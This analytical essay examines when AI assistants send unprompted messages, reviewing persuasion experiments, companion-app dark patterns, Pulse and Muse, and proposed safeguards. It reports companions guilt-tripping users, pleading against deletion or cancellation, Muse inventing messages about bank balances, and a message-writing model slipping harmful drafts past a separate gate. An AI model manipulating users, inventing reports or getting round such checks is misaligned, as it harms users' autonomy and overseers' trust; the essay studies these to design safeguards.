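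While another participant was visiting her boyfriend's city, her AI companion sent proactive notifications to her phone asking where she was and why she was with someone else. One said, "I could be better." A timing rule might have held these notifications until she was alone in the evening. That would have interrupted her less, but it would also have given her more time to dwell on them.

Other appeals were gentler. When a student said he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what it meant, and the conversation continued. Another participant had decided to delete her app after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her wonder whether she should.

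The study can't show how common such messages are. Chen and Hiniker recruited on social media, contacted some people because they had posted about their companions, and let participants choose which excerpts to share. Some participants valued the attention. One, who felt that his family didn't understand his autism, said his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid.

### How far AI can persuade people

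Messages can also influence people through argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. On average across versions of the experiment, a conversation moved people 9.4 points toward the model's position on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them an estimated 15.9 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 percent of the original change.

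These conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read a notification. But they were only 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single 200-word text by the same model, which implies that the text alone shifted people's views by about 7 points. A proactive message can also become a conversation if the person answers it.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to provide facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. The instruction to provide facts and evidence also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent.

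Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Personal information seemed to matter more in online debates among 900 people, where *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with human opponents. When GPT-4 had demographic data about its opponent, it was more persuasive than humans in 64.4 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. In a 2024 preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, GPT-4's advantage without the data was smaller and could have been due to chance. These results are compatible with the small gain from tailoring, because an AI can beat people by a wide margin while gaining little from the data. An assistant that reads its user's email would also have far more personal information than the models in either experiment.

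*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly. When the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A limit on message length might therefore reduce persuasion in a way that a timing rule can't. The effects faded, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

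Changing what people do seems to work differently from changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The second experiment compared eight strategies, including one that appealed to emotions, and all of them increased signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. The strategy that relied on facts about the issue changed opinions most but increased signing least. Overall, the paper found no sign that the versions that changed opinions most also led more people to sign.

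The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An assistant may likewise most easily push people toward things they already half want, such as a slightly nicer apartment than they can afford. A survey of its users' opinions could miss this influence completely. But the participants were paid to have the conversation, and signing a petition takes much less commitment than signing a lease.

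### Waiting for an opening

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This shifted their views by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, which shifted their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

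Natural openings were rare. The persuasive version brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of its conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the participants who had it had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, three weeks later, the share had risen to 60 percent. A proactive assistant would depend less on such openings because it can start the conversation itself.

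More openings might not have made the persuasion work, though. Participants whose earlier chats offered more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but their views did not change by a larger amount. The remarks had a median of only 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation. Participants also rated the persuasive version as more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose some customers.

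None of these experiments randomly varied when the persuasive message arrived. Velez and colleagues' chatbot waited for openings but was not compared with one that spoke at other times. Salvi and colleagues varied the opponent, the personal data and the topic. The evidence that timing changes the power of a message is only indirect. In *SoCRATES* (2026), an automated test of AI mediators, the best time to step in depended on the dispute. Calming emotions worked best early, while summaries helped more toward the end.

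*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded warnings much less often when the warnings didn't compete with another task. If this applies to other messages, manipulation could be more effective when the interruption cost is low, because the user has attention to spare. But the user could also use that attention to find flaws in the argument. Simon's father gave himself time to do this by refusing to sign anything in front of a salesman. An experiment that sent the same persuasive message at busy and quiet moments could test which effect is stronger.

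### Influence that helps

Some messages are valuable because they affect people's feelings or behavior. An assistant that asks how a hospital appointment went may comfort someone who has nobody else to tell. De Freitas and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 314 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Such conversations can reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. The conversations were scheduled, so the study is better evidence for the value of company than for the value of unprompted check-ins.

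Health prompts can also be welcome, but they need good timing. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) analyzes a trial of toothbrushing prompts. Twice a day, the system randomized whether to send a prompt, which it scheduled using the brushing times participants had given. But people often brushed at other times, so some prompts came too late to be useful, after they had finished. The analysis measured the timing of the prompts, not their effect on brushing.

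The toothbrushing prompt fits the older theory well. The participant has a goal, the message serves it, and the remaining problem is when to send it. An AI companion that pleads with someone not to leave is also trying to change their behavior, and it may time its message better. An assistant therefore has to distinguish between kinds of influence, not simply avoid influencing people. The timing formulas don't make this distinction.

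### The missing term

Defenders of decision theory can reply that none of this is a flaw in the theory. Horvitz's formula asks for the value of a message to the user, and a designer who substitutes the number of replies has filled it in wrongly. The formula can also include a separate cost for influence:

NEVA = EVTA − ECA − *I*

Here *I* is the expected harm from the message's effects on the user's feelings, beliefs or choices. In the earlier example, the estimated benefit was 5 cents and the interruption cost was 2 cents. If *I* is 35 cents, the result is 5 − 2 − 35, or −32 cents, so the program stays silent. For a toothbrushing prompt, *I* would be close to zero.

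This defense is mathematically correct, and it works for the worst cases. Nobody needs a precise figure to know that a chatbot shouldn't threaten suicide to keep a user. A designer could set *I* so high for pleas to stay that no estimated benefit would outweigh it. The defense also correctly attributes the fault to a missing term, since the interruption cost in the example was accurate.

For less obvious cases, someone has to estimate *I*. The model that writes the message is a poor choice because models can be bad at judging the value of their own questions. Asking users afterwards may not work either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that people backed their choice of product as often when a chatbot had actively persuaded them to choose it as when they hadn't been persuaded. Perhaps the chatbot had recommended good products, but successful persuasion also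 leaves people satisfied, so we can't tell from their satisfaction whether the chatbot influenced them.

### Preferences that change along the way

A harder problem arises if messages change the preferences that determine their value. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob would rate being shown one at −100. Once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will show him conspiracy theories, because over ten steps the total is −100 + 9 × 100, or 800.

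The system could instead judge everything by Bob's original preferences and never show him a conspiracy theory. But if Bob started using it after he had become a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep him one. It would also prevent changes that people would later be glad they had made.

A companion that sends a message every evening for 90 days could produce the same pattern on a smaller scale. Suppose its user dislikes the first ten messages, valuing each at −3 cents, then grows attached and values each of the other 80 at +1 cent. By the user's preferences at the time of each message, the total is a gain of 50 cents (−30 + 80). By the user's original preferences, it is a loss of $2.70 (90 × −3 cents). Whether the messages count as harmful, and therefore the value of *I*, depends on which preferences are used.

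If the messages were instead reminders to do exercises after a knee operation, with the same values, most people would say that the later preferences should count, because the user has come to appreciate something good for them. With the companion, many would trust the original preferences more. Since the values are the same in both cases, we can't use them to determine which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with the example of Bob, which can be rewritten so that the influence seems desirable without changing the mathematics.

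Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and all had flaws. Some rewarded influence that people wouldn't want, while others were so cautious that the system would often do nothing. The missing term can still be useful despite these flaws. The researchers point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences, and they think AI assistants may be able to as well. But choosing *I* involves a judgment about which changes are good for someone, and a designer can't get that judgment by measuring interruptions more accurately.

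### Harm that builds up over weeks

The effects of a message may also appear too late for the assistant to learn from them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

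At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to four points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations grew, especially fast among people with the warmer versions. They also became more likely to want AI companionship in the future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern researchers also study in addiction.

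Feeling sad when a conversation ends isn't necessarily harmful, since people miss their friends too. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. But their sense of being understood declined over the four weeks, and the conversations had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health. The relief from loneliness that De Freitas and colleagues describe may not last, since it came from a one-week study. Participants in Kirk's trial also talked at set times, and an assistant that wrote whenever its user seemed lonely might have stronger or more beneficial effects.

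If attachment does become harmful after several months, an assistant will have difficulty tracing the harm to particular messages. It can record a reply within seconds and link it to the message that prompted it. But an evening spent with an AI companion instead of friends might result from 90 messages, none of which did measurable harm alone. Running the trial for a year could reveal the total harm, but the assistant would already have sent the messages, and the user might no longer want them to stop.

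## Whose benefit the timing system serves

The company that runs an assistant may not want its messages to stop, because it earns little from people who no longer open the app. Horvitz's formula protects users only if the costs and benefits in it are theirs. A developer could keep the formula and its predictions about what the user is doing, but substitute the company's costs and benefits. The assistant would then send different messages, and users couldn't easily tell why.

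### One message, three objectives

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. At ten past two, an assistant finds an apartment that costs slightly more than its user can afford. The user is writing a report and will open the app at six anyway. They would pay 10 cents to hear about the apartment now instead of at six, and 32 cents to avoid the interruption. If the message arrives now, there is a 45 percent chance they will open it.

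A developer who wants users to open messages might give the gate one point for each message opened and deduct half a point for each one ignored. A developer who wants revenue might estimate that each open brings in an average of 6 cents from purchases, ads or renewed subscriptions, and that each message costs 0.2 cents in computing. That developer might also estimate that one recipient in 1,000 gets annoyed and turns messages off for good, which costs the company $15, or an average of 1.5 cents per message.

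| Objective | In favor of sending | Against sending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's willingness to pay | 10 cents | 32 cents | −22 cents: hold |
| Opens | 0.45 × 1 point | 0.55 × 0.5 points | +0.175 points: send |
| Company's revenue | 0.45 × 6 = 2.7 cents | 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7 cents | +1 cent: send |

All three calculations use the same facts about the afternoon, but only the first includes the user's 32 cents. That amount affects the other two only if the interruption makes the user ignore the message or turn messages off.

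The objectives often lead to the same decision. If a landlord offered a viewing at half past two that was worth $5 to the user, the user would probably open the message at once, and all three versions of the gate would send it. The decisions differ for messages that people open but wouldn't pay for, and a language model can write any number of those.

The objectives can also favor different times. Suppose the user is lying in bed at eleven at night. They have a 60 percent chance of opening the message, and they would then browse apartments for long enough to raise the average revenue per open from 6 cents to 12. The message is now worth 0.6 × 12 − 1.7, or 5.5 cents, to the company, so a gate that maximizes revenue would wait until eleven. A model of interruptions built for office hours might also treat this as a good moment because the user isn't working, although they would rather be asleep.

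Willingness to pay is an imperfect measure of what is good for someone, because people struggle to put a price on an interruption and may later disagree with their own figure. But even if the figure is inaccurate, it is still an estimate of what is good for that person, which is the right thing to measure.

### What the log leaves out

A well-meaning company can still end up with a gate that maximizes opens, because opens are easy to record. The log records a tap within seconds, but not whether the interruption kept the user from finishing a paragraph or whether they regretted it the next morning. A gate trained on taps, as Yahoo! JAPAN's was, predicts when people will respond, which may not be when they benefit.

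The log also counts a message as a success when the recipient would have seen the information anyway. Suppose 45 of every 100 recipients open the message about the apartment, and 40 of those would have seen the listing at six. The log shows 45 successes, but only five people learned of a listing they would otherwise have missed, and the message interrupted everyone who was busy. The company could discover this only by withholding the message from a random group of users and comparing them with the rest.

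The average open rate can rise when unhappy users turn the messages off. If half of 100 users like the messages and open 60 percent of them, while the other half dislike them and open 20 percent, the average is 40 percent. If 30 of the users who dislike the messages then turn them off, the average among the remaining 70 rises to 49 percent, although nobody's opinion has changed. Reactions in the JetBrains trial may have stayed stable for the same reason.

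Retraining can make these errors worse. If people open messages at nine in the evening, the gate sends more of them at nine. Some people then get used to checking their phones at that time, so the next round of data makes nine look even better.

### Companion apps that ask for attention

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five widely used companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They followed a script on newly reset Android phones, first signing up as a new user, then exploring each app's free features, and finally using it as a paying subscriber. They also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted any notifications, and then returned and sent a message.

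They were looking for *dark patterns*, which are designs that benefit the company to the user's disadvantage, intentionally or not. All five apps pressed users to return regularly. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for their first visit each day. The apps without daily rewards used other nudges, such as expressing worry when the user had been away or sending unprompted notifications.

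Linky went furthest, sending dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. To turn them off, users had to find at least four settings on two screens. The app also lets people chat with each other, and its notifications didn't make clear whether a message came from a person or an AI character. Users would find it hard to judge whether a message was worth an interruption without knowing who had sent it.

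Linky and Paradot also gave users in-app currency for turning notifications on. Horvitz's team, by contrast, asked how much people would pay to avoid an interruption. The exchange could be fair if users knew what they were giving up. But if, for example, the reward is worth 50 cents and the app sends 30 notifications a day, the user earns less than 2 cents per notification on the first day and, averaged over a month, less than a tenth of a cent. The user can spend the reward only inside the app, which gives them another reason to go back.

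A quiet channel can serve the same purpose. Replika keeps a "diary" of what its character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. The diary doesn't buzz, so it hardly interrupts the user, but Rauh and colleagues thought some entries seemed designed to get users to discuss certain topics and reveal more about themselves.

The audit covers new users in November 2025, and the apps may have changed since. It describes what the apps did but doesn't measure how people responded, so it can't show how many users found 30 messages a day unbearable and how many enjoyed them. It does show that some popular companion apps are designed with little regard for how interruptions affect people.

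### Pulse, a digest with an end

OpenAI's first large attempt at proactive messages was much more restrained. Pulse, launched in September 2025 for subscribers on its most expensive individual plan, did research overnight and delivered one set of short summaries each morning. After the last summary, it displayed "That's all for today." According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the product was "meant to work for you, not to keep you scrolling". Users could request topics for the next day or give each summary a thumbs up or down.

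A single daily delivery is the simplest form of batching, and a clear end makes it easier to stop reading. But Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* called it "a new feed to scroll". Each summary disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question. This kept old summaries from piling up, but it also gave people a reason to open the app every morning. OpenAI was already exploring additional messages at "the right moments throughout the day", such as a quick check before a meeting.

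Pulse chose its topics mostly using signals that users had some control over, including their saved memories, requests, ratings and connected apps. These are a better basis than opens alone, but ratings have a weakness too, because a user can give an interesting article a thumbs up before finding out that it will take up half the morning.

OpenAI announced the end of Pulse in June 2026 and moved its daily updates into scheduled tasks, which users set up themselves. The company explained on its help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, that it had seen "strong engagement" with tasks inside Pulse, "showing that people value having a dedicated place for proactive work". This explanation treats use as proof of benefit, the error described above. The error is milder here than in most cases because someone who sets up a task has asked for the result, while opening an uninvited message is much weaker evidence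 of benefit.

Scheduled tasks give users more control over timing than Pulse did. Users can choose an exact time or a broader window, such as the afternoon, and pause or delete a task from one page. A task can't run more than once an hour, and one that monitors something is supposed to notify the user only if it finds something worth reporting. OpenAI also says that unattended tasks may pause after a period of inactivity, whereas some companion apps respond to a user's silence by sending messages. Pausing these tasks saves OpenAI computing costs, so here the company and the user have the same interest.

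### What Muse sends between conversations

Meta's guidelines for its earlier chatbot characters listed user retention as one aim, and some of Muse's messages may have the same purpose. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reviewed more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees about Muse's unwanted behavior. Muse had written to employees about childcare they hadn't requested and orders they hadn't placed. One man who used it to check weather and tides for fishing received an extra line with the balances of two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. Paul couldn't establish whether the balances were someone else's or Muse had made them up.

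Ma (2026) reports in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues Muse appeared to be inventing these messages because of built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions. He added that the invented messages unfortunately tended toward "the most uncomfortable topics, like finances/security/safety".

If he is right, this is what one would expect from a system that has to send messages even when it has nothing to report. Pu's programming assistant had the same problem, but it made harmless offers of more help, while Muse sent messages about bank balances. Nothing suggests that Meta wanted alarming topics, but people are likely to open a message about their money, so a gate trained on opens would learn to send more messages like that.

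Meta described the cases as isolated and told Reuters that it had already dealt with many of the mix-ups. Its employees also use different versions of Muse from the public, so the posts don't show how often ordinary users receive such messages. A prompt meant to "engage" people could be intended to produce useful suggestions, so the word doesn't show how Meta measures success.

Another employee received a reminder from Muse to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She didn't recall letting Muse read her Signal messages. A colleague found that Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default, but Meta's spokesperson replied that users must opt in to this access. Besides the privacy problem, such reminders can override people's decisions about when to attend to their messages. Someone who has decided to answer a message after work is interrupted again,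 and someone who has muted a conversation may hear about it anyway.

iClarified's *Meta Launches Muse, a Personal AI Agent That Handles Everyday Tasks* (2026) describes a quieter channel in Muse, an Ideas tab where people can look at proactive suggestions when they want to. A timing system that served users would leave most suggestions there and send a notification only when the user would lose something by waiting.

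Users choose to receive texts from a dot by turning on texting in its profile. But OpenAI's announcement of the feature set no limit on the number of texts, though scheduled tasks have an hourly limit. It promised updates that "may be relevant", which could describe almost any message. By the user's own figures, the message about the apartment at ten past two was relevant but not worth sending.

Early reviewers were mostly pleased. TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* calls proactivity Muse's defining feature and describes its reminders with affection. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, tested Muse and Dots and thought they struck a good balance between helping and annoying. Both reviews appeared within seven weeks of Muse's launch. Kirk's participants also found a warm AI most engaging at the start.

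### Do subscriptions reward usefulness?

Companies can argue that their interests are closer to their users' than the apartment example suggests. A company funded by ads earns more when people look at the screen for longer. One that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from another message and has to pay for the computing. It needs people to renew their subscriptions, which they do when the product helps them.

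Dots fit this argument fairly well. They are available only on paid plans, and when OpenAI began showing ads to British users of its Free and Go plans in June 2026, it said more expensive plans would stay ad-free. But a company that sells subscriptions can also earn more when people use its product more. OpenAI sells individual Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, with more usage included at the higher prices, so a subscriber who gives a dot more work may eventually pay for a bigger plan. That may be a sign that the dot is worth the money, but it gives the company a reason to suggest more work.

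Muse is a harder case because it has a free tier. Meta has promised to keep everything people tell Muse out of its advertising systems, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. Keeping this promise would protect users' information but wouldn't limit how often Muse writes to them.

The companion apps are the best evidence against relying on subscriptions. All five sold subscriptions and still used dark patterns. Linky put its daily rewards on the screen that advertised its subscription. Four of the apps didn't explain clearly how to cancel. When the researchers told Nomi's character that they planned to unsubscribe, it asked them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. People may renew a subscription because it is useful, because they are attached to a character, or because they can't find the cancel button, and the company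 records the same payment in each case.

### Do annoying messages punish the sender?

Another argument is that a company can't send bad messages for long, because people will turn them off. Siegler accepts this, but he also thinks unprompted messages keep people using these services after they have tried their first idea. Instinct, a startup with a competing assistant, wrote to people from the beginning to tell them what it could do. Such tips help a new user who doesn't know what to ask for, but a year later they may help only the company.

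The earlier figures show how much the off switch protects recipients. The message about the apartment earns the company 2.5 cents after computing costs, and losing a recipient costs it $15, so sending is profitable as long as fewer than one recipient in 600 turns messages off. At exactly that rate, the $15 the company loses for every 600 messages cancels what it earns from them, while the recipients lose 22 cents each, or $132 in total.

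People may also have good reason to leave messages on. Suppose an assistant sends its user one message a month that is worth $5 to them, such as the landlord's offer, and 22 others that each cost them 22 cents. The 22 cost $4.84 in total, so the user is still slightly better off than with no messages. If the only choice is all or none, they should keep them all. The company can then send 22 bad messages that cancel nearly all the value of the good one.

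The evidence suggests that crude messages are more likely than tempting ones to drive users away. In De Freitas's experiments, a message that described grabbing the user's arm made people much more inclined to quit the app, but a hint about "one more thing" didn't. Badly timed messages can also reduce use of an app, as they did on the Chinese notification platform. A company that tracks its usage figures would probably correct mistakes like these.

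But people often tolerate disruption before they change a setting. The office workers Iqbal and Horvitz studied went back to email alerts that they knew disrupted them. Most of the volunteers in Pielot and Rello's study decided to turn some alerts off, but only after trying a day without any. The setting also has to be easy to find. People could disable Pulse with one switch, but it was labeled "Reference memories in Suggestions", and a switch with a more obvious name only hid Pulse from new chats.

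### Other ways to measure attention

A company can also keep its promise not to try to increase the time people spend on a product and still pursue engagement in other ways. OpenAI's promise that Pulse wouldn't keep people scrolling was consistent with its design, since the digest ended after a few summaries. But a digest that takes two minutes to read and disappears overnight could add little to time spent and still bring a large share of users back each day. Meta has disclosed that about a quarter of people with Muse accounts use it on any given day, but this figure doesn't separate those who came back because Muse was useful from those who came back because it had sent them a message.

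Zuckerberg has argued against industry-wide safety standards because he thinks companies already have incentives to build safe products: they want to earn consumers' trust and avoid legal trouble. The same reasoning could apply to notifications, but these incentives work best when people can see the harm and know who caused it. The employee who received two bank balances complained to his colleagues within the month, and Reuters heard about it. But someone who loses ten minutes a day to alerts about apartments slightly above their budget may never realize that the alerts are the cause.

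## Safeguards beyond timing

A sender may never see the harm its messages cause and may have no reason to look for it, so safeguards have to work even when the sender overestimates what a message is worth.

### A gate that doesn't write the messages

When one model both writes a message and scores it, the wording can raise the score. A separate gate would avoid this by working from facts: what changed, where the information came from, when it stops being useful, and whether the user asked for it. If the draft warns that someone else may take an apartment today, the gate would check the landlord's page for a deadline and ignore the warning if there was none.

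Liu and colleagues use a small gate to decide whether the assistant should speak. The gate runs before the language model writes the message, so nothing checks the wording. A second program could read the finished message and be allowed to block it, but not to raise its value.

The evidence for separate gates comes from cooperative settings. Liu's gate wasn't tested against a writer that had learned to get past it. If a gate wrongly passes 2 percent of bad drafts, a writer that submits 50 of them has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. A designer should therefore limit the number of drafts for each event as well as the number of messages. Separating the gate from the writer also achieves little if the company trains the gate on message opens, because both will then make the same mistake.

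### One attention manager for every app

If ten apps are each limited to three messages a day, the user can still receive 30. An attention manager on the phone could apply a single limit across all the apps. Each app would submit its messages with a deadline and a category, and the manager would schedule delivery based on how disruptive the user rates interruptions and how many messages they had already received that day.

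The app in Fitz and colleagues' trial was a crude version of this. It helped people concentrate by delivering notifications three times a day, but it couldn't make exceptions for urgent messages.

If urgent messages can skip the wait, every sender has a reason to label its messages urgent. The manager could give each app two urgent labels a month and return a label whenever the user agreed that the message was urgent. An assistant might then save its labels for a landlord's offer instead of using them for television discounts.

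Assistants can get around a manager by changing channels. A dot can write in Slack or by text message, and a phone can't easily distinguish its texts from a friend's. The manager's owner may also have a conflict of interest. Google makes both Android and the Gemini assistant, so a manager that Google controlled would screen Google's messages. Users would be safer if they could inspect the rules and install a manager from another company.

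### What an unprompted message may contain

Limits on content can prevent the hint about "one more thing" even though good timing can't, since a goodbye is a convenient moment to send it. An assistant could be allowed to discuss feelings when its user raises them, but not to describe itself as hurt or lonely in a message the user didn't request.

A rule against withholding information to attract a reply is easier to check. It would prohibit "I found something you'll love" but allow "The apartment on Elm Street is now $1,450 a month," after which the user might not need to open the app. The rule needs an exception for private matters, since few people want their test results on a lock screen. A company could abuse that exception by treating ordinary news as private.

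After a goodbye, the assistant could stay silent until the user returned or something they had asked about happened. But most people in De Freitas's data left without saying goodbye, so a broader rule would work better, requiring every unprompted message to report an event that the program can verify. This rule would have stopped the Maestro of Movie Magic and Muse's invented bank balances, but it would also stop a kind question about how someone's day went.

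De Freitas's audit found no manipulative replies from Flourish, which shows that a company can build a companion app without them. But the experiments compared single replies, so they don't show how much better off people would be after months without manipulative ones.

A writer can obey all these rules and still influence people by choosing which facts to report. In Hackenburg's experiments, AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. A check for guilt-tripping or flattery would miss a list of true but one-sided facts.

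Some harm may not appear in any message, or even in the user's own experience. *Convivial Conversational Agents* (Calvo and Peters, 2025) discusses assistants for people with dementia. An agent that takes over regular checkups could help with each one while giving relatives and nurses fewer reasons to talk to the patient. Calvo and Peters want designers to study the effects on relationships and groups as well as on individual users. Their argument rests on theory and examples, and they haven't tested the proposal as a safeguard.

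### Mood and the choice of moment

The data that lets an assistant detect when its user is free may also reveal when they are lonely, tired or bored. An empty calendar, a quiet room and a phone in use at eleven at night suggest a low interruption cost, but they might also suggest that the person would welcome any company.

A one-way rule could limit this by letting the assistant use an inferred mood to hold a message, but never to send one. Suppose the assistant normally estimates that an interruption costs a user 5 cents. If it infers that the user is upset, it may raise the estimate to 40 cents and wait. If it infers that the user is lonely and would welcome a message, it must leave the estimate at 5 cents. The rule would delay some comforting messages and prevent others.

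A gate can break this rule without a variable called "loneliness". If it learns that people reply most on Friday nights when they have no plans, it has found a proxy for loneliness. An auditor could check whether lonely people receive more messages than others in similar circumstances, but would have to find out who was lonely.

Designers don't always explain how they handle such information. Akhtar found that 56 of the 134 papers in the review did not discuss the inner states their systems collected.

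### What better timing is worth

Observing the user more improves timing, but the benefit may be small. In the earlier example, a user was focused 40 percent of the time, and an alert cost them 50 cents when they were focused and 5 cents otherwise. Suppose a message is worth 30 cents now and nothing later.

| What the assistant knows | What it does | Average gain per message |
|---|---|---|
| Only how often the user is focused | Always sends | 7 cents |
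| Whether the user is typing steadily | Sends when they aren't | 8.2 cents |
| Exactly when the user is focused | Sends when they aren't | 15 cents |

Watching for typing adds 1.2 cents of value per message, and perfect knowledge adds 8 cents. At three messages a day, perfect knowledge would be worth 24 cents a day. Some people would accept a camera and a microphone in exchange for that, but many wouldn't. The figures would be higher for someone whose interruptions cost more, such as a surgeon.

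Smart glasses make the choice starker. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, survey devices that can record subsets of what their wearers see, hear, say and handle. They propose maximizing the expected usefulness of the glasses while keeping privacy risk and social disruption below fixed limits:

maximize E[*U*] subject to *r* ≤ *r*ₘₐₓ and *c* ≤ *c*ₘₐₓ

*U* is usefulness, *r* is privacy risk and *c* is the cost of social disruption. The full version also limits delay, energy use and heat. In Horvitz's formula, a valuable enough message can justify any interruption, but with a fixed limit, no amount of usefulness can justify more surveillance than *r*ₘₐₓ allows. Someone still has to choose that limit.

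The phone could also withhold the detailed data and send the assistant only "busy" or "free". This would hide the reason for the user's mood, but a month of these signals could still show when the user sleeps and which evenings they spend alone.

### An off switch that lasts

In the earlier example, a user received one message a month worth $5 and 22 others that cost them 22 cents each, leaving a net gain of 16 cents. If they could turn off suggestions and keep messages from landlords, they would gain the full $5. A useful off switch therefore lets users turn off one category of message and keep the others. Users should also be able to reach it from the message, and their choice should apply to every channel and stay in effect after updates and reinstallation.

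About half of Pielot and Rello's volunteers were still following through on their plans to limit notifications two years later, so such choices can last. A company can undermine them by relabeling a suggestion as an "account update", by adding a new category with each feature and turning it on by default, or by asking the user every week to reconsider. New categories could instead start switched off, and the assistant could be required to wait for the user to bring up changing the limits.

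### Running a message through the checks

Of these safeguards, a content check should come first, so that tempting wording can't raise the estimate of a message's value. Deferral should come before the cap, so that a message that expires while waiting doesn't count toward the daily limit of three.

Suppose an assistant learns at 2:10 p.m. that the rent has dropped on an apartment its user liked, and that viewings end at 3:00. It drafts the message, "You won't believe what just happened on Elm Street!"

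1. **Content.** The check rejects the draft because it withholds the news. The assistant gets one more attempt and writes, "The Elm Street apartment is now $1,450. Viewings end at 3."
2. **Value.** The landlord's page confirms both facts. The user won't open the app until six, so the gate estimates that hearing now is worth $2.
3. **Deferral.** The user is busy and needs 20 minutes to get there, so the message can wait until 2:40 at the latest. They become free at 2:23.
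4. **Cap.** The user has received two messages today, and this is the third and last.
5. **Channel.** A silent banner would cost 1 cent and have a 40 percent chance of being noticed, for a net value of 79 cents. A buzz would cost 5 cents and the user would almost certainly notice it, for a net value of about $1.95. The phone buzzes.

A harmful series of messages can pass the same checks, because they judge each message separately. Suppose the user can afford $1,500 a month in rent. One evening, the assistant quietly mentions an apartment with a balcony for $1,520. The next week it finds one near a park for $1,570, and it continues this way for two months. Every message is true and complete and arrives when the user is free. The user likes the pictures and gives each message a thumbs up, so the value estimates rise. They eventually sign a lease for $1,700 and run short of money every month.

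The checks can also block something the user badly needs. Suppose the user's mother leaves a voicemail at two o'clock. She says she is frightened, complains that they never pick up, and asks them to call before her operation at four. The assistant's summary repeats the plea, so the content check rejects it as an emotional appeal. The assistant rewrites it as "New voicemail", which the gate classifies as routine, and the user doesn't hear the message until six, after the operation was due to start.

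Exempting messages from people would fix this case, but it would give the makers of companion apps a reason to make their characters look like people. Linky's notifications already left it unclear whether a message came from a person or a character.

Even an accurate check makes many mistakes at scale. Suppose an assistant writes one draft a day for each of 10 million people, and 1 percent of the drafts are harmful. A check that catches 95 percent of the harmful drafts and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest would let 5,000 harmful drafts through every day and block 198,000 harmless ones.

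### What the law covers

Regulation has mostly focused on companion chatbots and children. As of December 2026, no rule in this table governs when an assistant may interrupt an adult.

| Rule | Status | What it governs | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure, some content, break reminders | Everyone, with extra duties toward known minors |
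| California's SB 1119 | Signed; main duties start in July 2027 | Notifications, time limits, content, disclosure | Under-18s |
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force since November 2025 | Mainly disclosure | Everyone |
| New York's 2026 law | Signed; starts in January 2027 | Content and use of personal information | Under-18s |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | In force since February 2025 | Manipulative techniques | Everyone |
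| EU Digital Fairness Act | Not yet law | Expected to cover addictive design and dark patterns | Consumers |
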